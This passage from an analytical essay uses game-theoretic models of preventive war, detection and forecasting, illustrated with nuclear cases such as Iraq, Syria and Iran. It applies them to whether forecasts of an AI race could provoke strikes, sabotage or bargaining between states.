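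These distinctions help explain why studies of uncertainty and conflict seem to disagree. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, found that states are on average more prudent when the outcome of a war is more uncertain. They studied the uncertainty that remains even when everyone knows the size of the armies, because fighting is unpredictable. According to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), scholars had until recently agreed that evenly matched states, for which the outcome of a war is most uncertain, are more inclined to fight. That view can mislead because it considers each pair of states in isolation.

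Kaplow and Gartzke study a different uncertainty, about how much military power another state has. In *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations* (2021), they point out that research offers little guidance on where this uncertainty comes from. Fey reports that their 2014 paper found preliminary support for the idea that reducing it leads to less conflict. The two results are compatible, because better intelligence about an opponent's forces does not necessarily make a war more predictable. Neither result directly measures doubt about a technology that nobody has built yet.

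For AI, each of the three doubts that Patell and Guest list makes a forecast less likely to lead to a strike. Suppose an adversary of the United States sees a 70% chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 70% chance that it would then threaten the adversary's survival. The chance of all three is 34%. If p2 is zero when all three happen and 0.6 otherwise, its average is 0.39 and the adversary does not strike.

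A forecast that settled only the first question, by proving that such an advantage was possible, would raise the chance of all three to 49%. The average would fall to 0.31, and the adversary would strike even though it had learned nothing new about American progress or intentions. If the United States then persuaded it that the chance of the third was 60% instead of 70%, the average would return to just above the threshold. Patell and Guest therefore think that partial reassurance might be enough. They add that an adversary that expects to catch up might need reassurance only until it does.

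## Step three: ask whether the shift is chosen and can be deterred

In the examples so far, the rival's power changed whatever either state did. Such a shift is exogenous, and economic growth is the standard case. A shift is endogenous if it results from the rising state's own choice, such as building a bomb or doubling its army. Threats can deter a state from making that choice. If a declining state can credibly threaten to attack any rival that starts a weapons programme, the rival may never start one, and the attack never has to happen.

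Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, rapid shifts come from military investment, not economic growth. This is plausible over short periods, since a government can double its army in a year but not its population. But growth can add up over twenty years, and Krainin's result means that a slow, persistent shift may be enough to cause war.

### The investment game

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the state that might rise (the target) first decides whether to invest in its military. The investment takes time to produce power, which gives the declining state a chance to act. The declining state sees a signal that may reveal the investment, then chooses whether to strike. If it doesn't strike, any investment matures and the target can demand better terms.

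A simplified version of Debs and Monteiro's model fits the running example, though the numbers are not theirs. The declining state's chance of winning stays at 0.6 unless the target invests. Investing reduces the target's payoff by 0.9 and lowers the declining state's chance of winning to 0.2 from next year. The declining state makes the offers, so if nobody invests or fights, it gets 7 and the target gets 3. War this year is worth 5 to the declining state and 3 to the target, as before.

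Suppose the declining state always sees an investment. If the target invests, the best peace the declining state could get is worth 3.7, so it would strike. The target would get 3 from the war, minus the 0.9 it had invested, so it does better not to invest. If the investment would lower the declining state's chance of winning only to 0.4, peace would still be worth up to 5.5 to the declining state, which would tolerate the investment. The target would then invest and get 3.6 instead of 3. Neither case leads to war. This is Debs and Monteiro's result that, when investment is perfectly visible, the declining state tolerates small shifts and deters large ones.

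Now suppose the declining state detects only half of all programmes but has no false alarms. A target that invests unseen and escapes attack gets 6.6 before costs (0.3 of this year's income, plus 0.9 × 7), which is 3.6 more than it would get by holding back. If the declining state trusted every clean report, the target would invest, since half of 3.6 is more than 0.9. But if the target always invested, a clean report would be no evidence of restraint, and the declining state should always attack. If the declining state always attacked, the target would have no reason to invest.

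No fixed plan works for both sides, so each must randomise. The target invests 71% of the time, and the declining state strikes after half of its clean reports. At these odds, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. A target that invests escapes attack a quarter of the time, which is just often enough to cover the cost of investing. After a clean report, there is still a 56% chance of a hidden programme, which makes peace and war equally good for the declining state.

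War breaks out 68% of the time. In 14% of all cases, the declining state attacks a target that has invested nothing. Its intelligence correctly finds no programme, but the state attacks anyway because a hidden programme would have produced the same report.

| Chance of detecting a programme | Target invests | Chance of war | Chance of a mistaken strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 75% | 33% |
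| 25% | 63% | 72% | 25% |
| 50% | 71% | 68% | 14% |
| 70% | 81% | 64% | 3% |
| Above 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Better detection steadily reduces mistaken strikes, but it hardly reduces the risk of war until detection passes 75% and investing stops being worthwhile for the target. Below that point, the target invests more often as detection improves, because the declining state trusts clean reports more and is less likely to strike after receiving one. An intelligence agency that raised its detection rate from 25% to 70% would almost end mistaken strikes but do little to prevent war.

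The critical detection rate depends on what the programme costs the target. If the cost fell from 0.9 to 0.36, a 10% chance of escaping attack would make the programme worthwhile, so the declining state would have to detect more than 90% of programmes to deter them.

Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming. In the example with detection at 50%, halving the declining state's cost of war makes the target more cautious, and it invests only 59% of the time. The declining state still strikes after half of its clean reports, but more of those reports are now true, so mistaken strikes rise from 14% to 21% of cases. The overall risk of war falls slightly, to 65%. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

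### A suspect that can open its doors

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) analyzes a game in which an innocent target can prove its innocence. The target secretly decides whether to build a nuclear bomb. If it doesn't build one, it can open its facilities to inspectors and avoid any attack. If it stays closed, its enemy receives an intelligence report of "bomb" or "no bomb" and then decides whether to strike. The report can be wrong in either direction, and both sides know the error rates.

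Some suspected states could open up to scrutiny with little harm to themselves. Others would rather be attacked, perhaps because their rulers fear looking weak at home or to their neighbours. The enemy doesn't know which kind of state it faces.

What happens depends on whether the reports are accurate enough. On a scale where 1 is the suspect's best outcome (it has a bomb and nobody attacks) and 0 its worst (it loses the bomb in an attack), let w be the value of having no bomb and no attack. Let r be the value of having no bomb and suffering an attack anyway. The critical accuracy is

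(1 − r) / (1 − r + w).

Below this level, the enemy always attacks after a "bomb" report and sometimes attacks after a "no bomb" report. Above it, the enemy never attacks after a "no bomb" report and sometimes does not attack after a "bomb" report.

An enemy with excellent intelligence may still hesitate to attack when that intelligence points to a bomb. A suspect that expects the enemy's intelligence to be accurate will rarely build a bomb, so a report of one has a good chance of being a false alarm.

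In the paper's example, w is 0.15, r is 0.1, and 90% of suspects are of the kind that never opens. The formula gives a critical accuracy of about 86%, but the reports are only 80% accurate. The enemy attacks in 73% of cases. When a suspect has stayed closed but built nothing, and the report is correct, the enemy still attacks 37.5% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the same formulas give an attack in only 18% of cases, and the chance that the suspect builds a bomb falls from 74% to 11%. Suspects that could easily open up no longer do so, because the reports protect them well enough.

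Better intelligence never leaves the suspect worse off in this game. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that the suspect might even want to help its enemy spy on it, for example by leaking information.

The two models differ mainly in what the attacker doesn't know. In Debs and Monteiro's, the attacker knows what the target wants but not what it has done. In Jelnov and colleagues' later game, the attacker is also unsure how much the target would mind an inspection, so a refusal proves little. Debs and Monteiro consider inspections too, but there the target is unsure whether the attacker has another motive, such as seizing the target's resources. A target that suspects such a motive has less to gain from proving its innocence. Unlike Debs and Monteiro, Jelnov and colleagues have pinpoint strikes in mind, and their two countries don't bargain over a prize.

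A later paper, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser 2018), adds a suspect that hopes to provoke an attack because being attacked would win it support at home and abroad. The attacker can still strike by mistake after a correct report that there is no bomb.

Secrecy can also protect a state that has built nothing. The 2017 paper contrasts its results with an earlier model by Baliga and Sjöström, in which an opportunistic enemy attacks only if it thinks the suspect has no weapon, since a weapon would deter it. Ambiguity then makes the suspect less likely to build. Which model fits AI depends on whether a finished system could protect its owner. Bluffing about having a decisive strategic advantage might work, because a state that really had one could punish an attack. But a state that is only suspected of working towards one can't rely on that threat,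 and ambiguity may make an attack more likely.

### Is an AI lead a decision?

The investment game describes a secret weapons programme better than it describes an industry. Companies build most advanced AI to sell it. Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, compare AI to electricity, which improved many weapons without being a weapon itself. They expect commercial incentives to keep breakthroughs fairly public. Mueller, in the same volume, points out that the US government has only limited influence over the private firms that own most American AI infrastructure. A foreign threat to Washington may therefore not sway the people who decide how much to build.

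Commercial revenue can also lower the net cost of investing in AI. In the example, the target gives up 0.9 and gains only power in return, but AI companies expect their data centres to make money even if no army uses them. As the net cost of a programme approaches zero, the detection rate needed to deter it approaches 100%. If the programme makes a profit, the target loses money by holding back, so the declining state has to threaten something worse than the loss of that profit. The threat of a strike on the data centres might be enough, since a strike would destroy the business along with the military potential.

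Governments do make some of the choices that matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. A government can also take over a private project or put a commercial model into its weapons. A rival could hope to deter such steps if it could see them.

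Military investments in AI are hard to detect. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspections thorough enough to tell its military uses from its civilian ones would expose algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. They also expect AI to let militaries convert some civilian systems, such as drones, to military use within hours instead of months. That threatens Debs and Monteiro's model, which assumes that the declining state has time to act between the investment and the shift. If conversion takes hours, a state can stay within any agreed limit until it needs the weapon. Its rival would have to deter it from building the civilian capacity itself, which governments control least.

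Brundage, another contributor, suggests accounting for how companies and countries use large amounts of computing power, so that little of it remains unexplained. In the game, this would raise the detection rate, provided the owners of the computing power cooperated.

Delays in detection matter too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that could all benefit from moving more slowly. Rivals see a firm's capabilities only after a lag, when it deploys them. A longer lag makes it more tempting to break an arrangement to slow down, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model is about firms, but a government that kept its best systems secret would face the same temptation.

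Analysts disagree about how much governments can learn about each other's AI. IAPS expects China to follow technical progress inside American projects closely, because US security is probably too weak to prevent it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious level of progress at which to attack. Both could be right, because a spy who steals test results learns what a system can do now but still has to judge how close it is to providing dominance. IAPS adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders might detect a project but not see it as a threat.

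### When the target has nuclear weapons

In the investment game, deterrence works only if the declining state prefers war to the shift. War with a nuclear power could do far more damage than the example assumes. If each side lost 3 by fighting instead of 1, fighting now would be worth only 3 to the declining state, while peace would be worth up to 5.5 even after a fall to 0.2. The declining state would not attack, because accepting the shift would be better than fighting. The target would know this and invest openly, so even perfect detection would not deter the investment.

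Fearon argues in the same volume that nuclear weapons also give the declining state less to fear. He thinks AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence reliable, because no one could test such a complex operation in advance and the other side would have many countermeasures. A state that could still destroy a few of its rival's cities would remain dangerous to invade, whatever the rival's AI could do. If he is right, neither the United States nor China has much reason to fight over AGI, and each would struggle to deter the other from building it.

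Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. They warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

A state risks less by threatening sabotage than by threatening war. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), described by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), is a form of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. According to the RAND essay, the threat of such attacks is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mueller similarly thinks that crippling American AI by bombing would take more than a few small strikes. But he also thinks that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, and that a state that expected to go undetected would be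 hard to deter with threats of retaliation.

Deniable attacks that do the attacker little harm bring back the problem of mistaken strikes. Suppose the declining state's loss from war is still 3, but it can secretly wreck a programme at a loss of 0.5, with no risk of retaliation. Its loss from a hidden programme would be 3.6, so sabotage is worthwhile whenever the chance that one exists is above about 14%. In the original example, it needed to be 56% sure before going to war. With detection at 50%, the declining state would sabotage an innocent target in 38% of cases, compared with 14% for mistaken war. The example assumes that sabotage works, but Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much. If an attack did come to light, the victim might retaliate, so repeated mistaken sabotage could still lead to war.

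### Why detection can calm when a forecast does not

Suppose again that war costs each side 1, and that both states know an AI programme would lower the declining state's chance of winning to 0.2. The two states stay at peace if the target can give up the programme and the declining state can see whether it has, but they go to war if the same fall comes from growth that nobody can stop.

If the target chooses whether to pursue the shift and can be deterred, good detection makes preventive war less likely because the declining state can base its response on what the target does. A target that holds back can count on being left alone, and the declining state doesn't need to attack on suspicion. If the target can't stop the shift, its promises about later years remain worthless, and a better forecast only makes the declining state surer that it should fight now.

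When the target can choose whether to cause the shift, a more alarming forecast can prevent it peacefully. If both states expect the programme to lower the declining state's chance to 0.4, the target goes ahead and the declining state accepts it. If new evidence leads both to expect 0.2 instead, the threat to attack becomes credible and the target holds back. But this works only if the declining state can reliably detect programmes. If it could detect only half of them, the same evidence would raise the risk of war from zero to 68%.

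Many AI shifts would probably combine growth that no one can stop with government decisions that a rival could deter. Suppose commercial growth alone would lower the declining state's chance of winning to 0.45, and a secret military programme would lower it further, to 0.2. The declining state can tolerate the commercial growth, and with good detection it can deter the military programme. But if a better forecast showed that commercial growth alone would lower its chance to 0.3, the state would have a reason to strike even if inspectors could prove that no military programme existed. An analyst therefore needs to estimate how much of the predicted shift would remain if the rival's government stopped everything it could.

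## Step four: work out what a precise date does to the timing of a strike

A declining state can use the strike threshold to judge whether fighting is better than accepting a shift, but not to decide when to fight. Governments can usually delay a strike, and one that makes sense this year may still make sense next year. Suppose both sides know the shift will be large enough to justify a war and are unsure only about when the shift will happen.

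A declining state that waits delays the losses of war and may find war unnecessary, because the rival's programme may fail or the two sides may agree to limit it. But the shift may arrive before the state realises how close it is, and it will then have missed its chance to strike.

### A worked example of waiting

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The declining state gains 0.3 by delaying a strike for a year. If the shift arrives during that year, the state has missed its window and is worse off by 2 than if it had struck in time. It strikes once the chance of the shift arriving within a year exceeds 15%, because at 15% the expected loss from waiting (0.15 × 2) equals the gain of 0.3.

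If the shift has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, waiting has an expected loss of 0.4, so the state strikes now. If the yearly chance is 10%, the expected loss is 0.2, so the state waits. It faces the same odds each year, so it keeps waiting and never strikes, even though the shift will eventually come unless something stops it.

Suppose forecasters work out that the shift will come in year five, which is the average wait for a shift with a 20% yearly chance. The state can safely wait for four years, then has one last chance to strike at the start of the fifth. The forecast leaves four years for diplomacy, but both sides know in advance that the danger of war will be concentrated at that point.

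If the danger has a one-in-five chance of passing each year (the 0.3 already allows for this), it will still be there after four years 41% of the time, so knowing the date cuts the chance of war from 100% to 41%. But if the yearly chance of the shift was 10%, the state would never have struck without a date. If forecasters then find that the shift will come in year ten, the state waits nine years and strikes if the danger remains, which happens 13% of the time.

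Forecasters can also find that the shift is due much sooner or later than average. The last column of the table accounts for every arrival year they might find.

| Yearly chance of the shift | War if the state knows only the odds | War if the shift will come in the average year | War with an exact date, over all possible years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 13% (year 10) | 36% |
| 20% | 100% | 41% (year 5) | 56% |
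| 50% | 100% | 80% (year 2) | 83% |

A precise date, like a precise estimate of the shift's size, can make an alarmed state less likely to attack and a calm state more likely to. It also delays many of the wars it doesn't prevent.

Most forecasts give a range of dates. If the shift is equally likely to come in any of the next nine years, the state waits three years and strikes at the start of the fourth. If the shift hasn't happened by then, the chance that it will come within the year has risen to one in six, because only six years are left. But there is a one-in-three chance that it has already happened and the state is too late to strike. If forecasters narrow the range to years four to six, the state still strikes at the start of year four, but always before the shift. In this case, the narrower range makes war more likely without delaying the strike.

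Reliable warning can partly substitute for a precise date. Suppose the yearly chance of a shift is 20%, but intelligence would detect half of all shifts early enough for a strike. The chance that the window closes without timely warning is then 10% a year, so the state can wait for a warning before striking.

The example assumes that a strike works. The scholar Scott Silverstone, interviewed in Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War* (2019), advises hesitation. He argues that in most historical cases, countries that fought preventive wars created the greater danger they had hoped to avoid, by provoking hostility and a desire for revenge. It is hard to know what would have happened without those wars, but a less effective strike would give the state more reason to wait. If a strike would achieve only half as much, the loss from missing the window would be 1 instead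 of 2, and the state would wait unless the yearly chance exceeded 30%.

### Watching a programme make progress

The yearly chance of a shift usually rises as the rival's programme advances. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model this process in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). One state is trying to build nuclear weapons and has to complete two stages of work. In each period, the state watching it either receives a reliable report of which stage the programme has reached or learns nothing.

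Without a deal, the first state always keeps building, since a bomb would win it better terms. If the shift in power would be small compared with the costs of war, the watcher tolerates the programme throughout. Otherwise it tolerates the first stage and attacks as soon as it learns that the second has begun. A report that the programme is still in the first stage removes the watcher's suspicions for now.

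If no reports arrive, the watcher grows more suspicious, because it knows that the other side has been working all along. Let ε be the chance of completing the first stage in one period, and λ the chance of completing the second. After i periods without a report, the probability that the programme has reached the second stage is

εS / (1 + εS), where S = α + α² + … + αⁱ and α = (1 − λ) / (1 − ε).

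Suppose a period is a year, ε is 30% and λ is 10%. The watcher's suspicion rises to 28% after one silent year, 60% after three and 77% after five. If the second stage is easier than the first, with λ at 50%, suspicion never rises above 43%, because a rival that had reached the second stage would probably have a bomb by then, and in the model everyone would know about it.

After long enough without news, the watcher may attack on suspicion alone, and may find that the programme was still in its first stage. How long it waits depends on much the same trade-off as in the worked example. In Bas and Coe's account, waiting avoids the losses of war for longer and allows time for reassuring news, but gives the programme more chances to succeed.

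A slightly faster programme is more likely to succeed, but a much faster one is generally less likely to, because the watcher attacks so much sooner. Delaying a programme can therefore help it succeed if the delay makes the watcher more patient.

Better monitoring reduces mistaken wars but often makes war more likely overall. If a watcher attacks only when it has proof of the second stage, and λ is 10%, Bas and Coe's formula gives a 47% chance of war when the watcher has a 10% chance of getting a report in each period. Raising the chance of a report to 50% raises the chance of war to 82%, because the watcher catches more programmes before they succeed. For an impatient watcher that attacks after a single silent period, with ε at 30%, the same improvement slightly lowers the chance of war, from 97% to 95%, because reassuring reports sometimes arrive in time.

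Unlike in the investment game of step three, detection alone never persuades the rising state to stop, so better information mostly helps the watcher attack in time. A deal could change that. In a sequel, Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. The watcher can enforce a late deal by threatening immediate conflict, whereas it relies on the threat of sanctions to enforce an early one. But a late deal must offer the rising state more. If the rising state expects that offer, it will refuse an early deal and keep building. Four years of warning may therefore produce less diplomacy than the worked example suggests.

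### The evidence from nuclear programmes

Bas and Coe tested their theory on past nuclear programmes. They counted a programme as nearing success if the low end of the US intelligence estimate was four years or less until a bomb. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of these cases, compared with 1.9% of the others. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to consider an attack seriously when success looked near.

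The figures support the idea that governments wait until a threat seems close. But the dataset has only 219 cases, so the comparison of attack rates is based on about a dozen attacks at most, and even when success looked near, there was no attack in about 94% of cases. The estimates are also mostly American, even where the likely attacker was another country. Bas and Coe had to infer some episodes from limited evidence, including US consideration of an attack on Libya in 2003, though they report that dropping these additions does not change the results qualitatively. Causation could also run the other way, if governments already thinking about an attack demand more intelligence and get more alarming estimates.

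Two of the best-known strikes don't fit the prediction well. Bas and Coe classify Iraq's programme before 1981 and Syria's before 2007 as clearly in the first stage, because neither country had finished a suitable reactor. Israel bombed both reactors anyway. One likely reason is that attacking a reactor releases less radiation if it hasn't started running. The opportunity to strike can therefore pass years before a country is close to having a bomb.

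Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 also suggests that the window for a strike matters separately from the shift in power. Israeli airstrikes in 2024 had destroyed radars belonging to several of Iran's air-defence batteries, according to the Washington Institute. A source told The Nightly, in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, that Israel expected Iran to rebuild those defences by the second half of 2025. The newspaper attributes the timing mainly to this opportunity, not to new intelligence that Iran was rushing to build a weapon. Israel publicly said it was pre-empting a near-term nuclear danger, but The Cipher Brief points out that US intelligence and many independent experts believed Iran had not yet taken the step towards building a bomb.

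An analyst therefore needs to estimate both when the rival will become stronger and when a strike will stop working. In the worked example, a state that knows the shift is five years away will still strike now if it expects its rival's new defences to make a strike impossible next year. A more precise forecast of the shift won't let it wait longer.

### Why distant threats often lead to cooperation

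Many declining states do not seem to be watching for the last good moment to attack. *Over the Horizon* (Edelstein, 2017) argues that leaders tend to put off dealing with distant threats and prefer the immediate gains from cooperation. Uncertainty about the future makes them more reluctant to act early. Cooperation between rising and declining powers is therefore more common than theories of preventive war suggest, although the declining power may later regret it.

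Edelstein studies the rise of Germany in the late nineteenth century, the United States around 1900, Germany between the world wars and the Soviet Union at the start of the Cold War. In the 1920s, Britain could have acted early to constrain Germany, but it was preoccupied with its economy and chose to wait. Germany also had to choose between acting early and waiting, and its foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, understood that early aggression would damage its long-term aims. In a short piece on the book published by Marshal Zeringue (2017), Edelstein adds that states have an incentive to manipulate how far ahead their rivals look. Stresemann's reassurances helped persuade other powers to relax the restrictions of the Treaty of Versailles, whether or not he was sincere.

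The argument fits the finding in step one that patient states have more reason to strike. For a leader who cares mostly about the next few years, the effect of a precise date depends on how near it is. Such a leader has good reason to leave the shift to a successor if the forecast puts it fifteen years away, but a forecast of three years may end the cooperation.

Edelstein applies this reasoning to China in *Competition with China and the Future of the Asian International Order* (2019). The United States and China cooperated for decades while Washington dealt with more immediate threats and Beijing waited for its power to grow. As China became more assertive in the South China Sea, American officials paid more attention to the long term and relations worsened. Edelstein still thinks nuclear weapons limit the chance of a major war, so the end of cooperation need not lead to a preventive strike.

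The theory's main weakness is measurement. Albert Wolf, reviewing the book for the Modern War Institute, objects that Edelstein never explains how to measure a leader's time horizon. Without a separate measure, an analyst could easily infer a short horizon from the cooperation it is supposed to explain. Wolf also criticises the assumption that China will keep rising. In *Summer Reading* (2018), an interview with Georgetown College, Edelstein admits he doesn't know whether time horizons belong to states or to individual leaders. If they belong to leaders, an election could change how a government responds to a forecast even when the forecast date stays the same.

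The 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran is weak evidence that a more distant date discourages a strike, because the date had hardly changed. According to the Washington Institute, the 2005 estimate had judged that Iran was unlikely to have enough material for a bomb before the early to mid-2010s, and the 2007 estimate gave a range of 2010 to 2015. The bigger news was that Iran had halted its weapons programme. The Israeli columnist Alex Fishman, quoted in The Forward, wrote that a military strike was "off the table" if a nuclear Iran was another five or six years away, but he also noted that even this later date depended on Iran restarting the work.

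### How a rising state responds to a known date

So far, we have assumed that the forecast doesn't affect the date. But if the rising state knows when its rival plans to strike, it can try to change the date or make the strike fail.

A rising state can hide its progress. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* describes how American intelligence failures gave Israel time to build its vulnerable nuclear facility at Dimona. Had the United States discovered the project a year or two earlier, it might have pressed France and Norway to stop supplying it. An accurate early forecast might therefore have led to diplomatic pressure and no strike.

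A rising state can also protect its facilities. Iran spread its nuclear programme over more than half a dozen sites and buried some of them. The Washington Institute warned that an attack might not destroy them all. Such measures can make a strike less attractive, but they also give the rival a reason to strike before they are finished.

The rising state's most dangerous response is to speed up. In the worked example, the declining state plans to strike at the start of year five. If the rising state can secretly finish in year four, it avoids the attack. The declining state may anticipate this and plan to strike a year earlier, which gives the rising state a reason to finish earlier still. This continues until further acceleration would cost too much or become impossible to hide. A date that seemed to allow four years for diplomacy may therefore allow only one or two. Speeding up openly is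 no safer, because in Bas and Coe's model a much faster programme usually prompts an earlier attack.

The rising state could instead stop just short of a weapon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines Iran's attempt to benefit from this position between 2023 and mid-2025. In theory, adversaries might hold back for fear that Iran would respond to pressure by quickly building a bomb. But being close to a bomb can also invite a preventive attack, as Israel's strike in June 2025 showed. Stopping short reassures a rival more if it lengthens the time needed to finish a weapon than if it leaves the rival only weeks to respond.

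### Repeated false alarms

From the mid-1990s, US intelligence estimated that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within five to ten years. Estimates in 2001 and 2005 gave the same interval, which one observer called a "rolling estimate" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, 2008). As long as the estimated date stays five years away, it gives a government that is willing to wait no reason to strike this year.

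An estimated date can keep moving back without each estimate having been a mistake. These estimates concerned what Iran would be capable of, and a country can slow down or change its plans. Still, leaders who remember several missed dates may discount new warnings. Suppose a warning would once have convinced them that the shift had a 20% chance of arriving within a year. If past false alarms lead them to halve that figure, they will wait, even if the latest warning is right.

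Leaders can learn this lesson from a false alarm only if they did not act on it. Had they struck after the first warning, the war might have destroyed the evidence that the warning was wrong. A forecaster who expects leaders to discount warnings may also be tempted to exaggerate the next one. Exaggeration can restore urgency for a while, but it makes a mistaken strike more likely and later warnings even less credible.

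### AI dates that move, and warnings that come late

Forecasters often revise their dates for advanced AI, so a single year can seem more precise than it is. Suppose the best estimate is that the shift will come in year five, but each year there is a 20% chance that a sudden breakthrough will bring it immediately. The state then faces at least as much risk each year as in the original example, so it strikes now. If each revision moves the date by only a year, the state can wait almost as long as with a fixed date, though it may strike a year early to be safe. An analyst should therefore ask how far the date could move before the next review, as well as how wide the current range is.

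Moving the forecast date later gives diplomacy more time, and a date that slips by a year every year could postpone a strike indefinitely. But a revision to an earlier date can leave no time for diplomacy, as leaders might discover that they have only weeks to decide or have already missed the best moment for a strike.

Bas and Coe assume that a government which has decided to tolerate a programme does not review that decision until some time has passed or new intelligence arrives. That is reasonable for a nuclear programme that takes years. If AI systems could produce a military advantage within months, the whole shift might happen between two reviews. Leaders would also need a warning early enough to act on it. If they get three months' notice but need six to prepare an attack, the notice does not make waiting any safer.

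The problem may be less severe for a state that already has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly, because it can use its own experience to judge how long a rival would need to catch up. A state without AGI has to estimate both what the technology can do and how soon it will arrive. Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war relatively more likely when a state is trying to keep a monopoly.

Governments could respond to short warnings by preparing attacks in advance, for example by gaining access to a rival's computer networks before deciding whether to damage them. This would let them wait longer, because they could still act on a few weeks' notice. But acting on such short notice would leave them little time to check whether a warning was false, and a rival that discovered the preparations might conclude that an attack was about to begin.

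## Step five: ask whether sharing the forecast opens a settlement

The earlier steps mostly assumed that both states hold the same forecast. Often only one state has it, and sharing it with the other can either prevent a war or start one.

### When only one side expects the shift

Suppose only the declining state knows that its chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The rising state expects no change. It thinks the years after this one are worth up to 6.3 to its rival, well above the 5 that war is worth, so it offers none of this year's income. The declining state knows those years are worth at most 4.5, so it attacks. If the rising state had known about the shift, it could have offered half of this year's income or a little more, and both sides would have avoided the war.

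The declining state can explain why it is alarmed, but a state that just wanted more income could give the same explanation. The rising state is more likely to believe its own scientists, or evidence it can check.

Now suppose only the rising state knows what is coming. If the fall will be to 0.4, the rising state loses half a year's income by telling its rival, but there is no war. If the fall will be to 0.2, telling its rival leads to war. The declining state would have stayed at peace if it hadn't known, but it attacks once it learns that peace is worth at most 3.7. The rising state gets 3 from that war and at least 6.3 if it keeps quiet, so it has a strong reason to hide what it knows.

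| Who expects the shift at first | Fall to 0.4 | Fall to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the declining state | Sharing prevents a war | War with or without sharing |
| Only the rising state | Peace with or without sharing | Sharing causes a war |

Two governments may still go to war when they privately hold the same forecast. If both expect the declining state to fall to 0.4, but the rising state thinks its rival hasn't noticed, the rising state still offers nothing and the declining state still attacks.

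The table assumes that the two sides can bargain only over income. In the right-hand column, a settlement needs something more.

### A deal that both sides want but cannot keep

If both states know about the fall to 0.2, the declining state gets 5 from war and at most 3.7 from peace, so it needs another 1.3 to match what war offers. The rising state gets 6.3 from that peace and only 3 from war. It could give up 1.3 and keep 5, which is still 2 more than it would get by fighting.

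The declining state already receives all of this year's income, so the extra payment has to come later. A payment worth 1.3 today would have to be about 1.44 if made next year. The rising state could instead spread it out by leaving its rival with 44% of the region's income every year, even though it could push that share down to 30%.

By next year, however, the rising state would win a war with probability 0.8. Fighting would then be worth 7 to it, more than the 5.6 or so it would get by keeping the promise. It would therefore demand the larger share, and the declining state would agree because it could get only 1 by fighting.

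If both governments share the forecast, they can work out in advance how much the rising state should pay, but they can also see that it will have no reason to pay. To settle, they have to change either how strong the rising state becomes or what it loses by breaking its word.

### Bargaining over the shift

Chadefaux proves in *Bargaining over power* that two states with complete information never have to fight if they can negotiate over power itself. In the basic model, each offer divides both a territory and the military resources that determine who would win in the next period. The result holds no matter how large or fast the shift would have been. A rising state that gives up resources now won't be strong enough to demand better terms later, so the other state doesn't have to rely on its goodwill.

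As step two showed, such a limit can prevent the war in the running example. Holding the declining state's chance of winning at about 0.34 is enough, and the rising state still keeps nearly two thirds of its expected gain in power.

The limit has to last, though. If it expired after one year, the declining state's chance of winning would by then be down to 0.34, war would be worth only about 2.4 to it, and it would tolerate a further fall to 0.2. Foreseeing this, it would rather attack today than accept a one-year limit.

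Slowing the shift can also prevent war. If the fall to 0.2 takes place in equal steps over four years, and the rising state hands over all the income until the fall is complete, peace is worth about 5.4 to the declining state, compared with 5 for war. Over three years, peace is worth 4.9, slightly less than war. If the programme instead stops for three years and the whole fall then happens at once, the declining state faces the original choice between 5 from war and 3.7 from peace when the pause ends. A pause prevents the war only if the two sides use the time to agree on something else.

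States have often bargained over power. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the rebuilt French navy at two thirds the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the First World War, Britain had the world's largest navy, but the United States was building one that it intended to be "second to none". Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to limit their fleets, and the Americans scrapped both finished ships and ships under construction.

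These cases don't prove the agreements prevented wars, since Britain and the United States might have stayed at peace anyway. Chadefaux replies that hindsight makes their rivalry look milder than it was. Many other bargains may leave no trace, because a state that expects a hostile reaction can quietly decide not to arm. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test.

The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, may be a closer model for AI. France had reason to fear German recovery, and earlier arms control had failed to stop Germany's rise. The treaty let German industry grow but put coal and steel, which any large war would need, under a common High Authority. The Authority could impose fines but had no force of its own. Its monitoring mattered more, because it would warn France early if Germany diverted steel to weapons. Computing power could play a similar role for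 AI because both civilian and military programmes need it.

### Why states may refuse to limit their power

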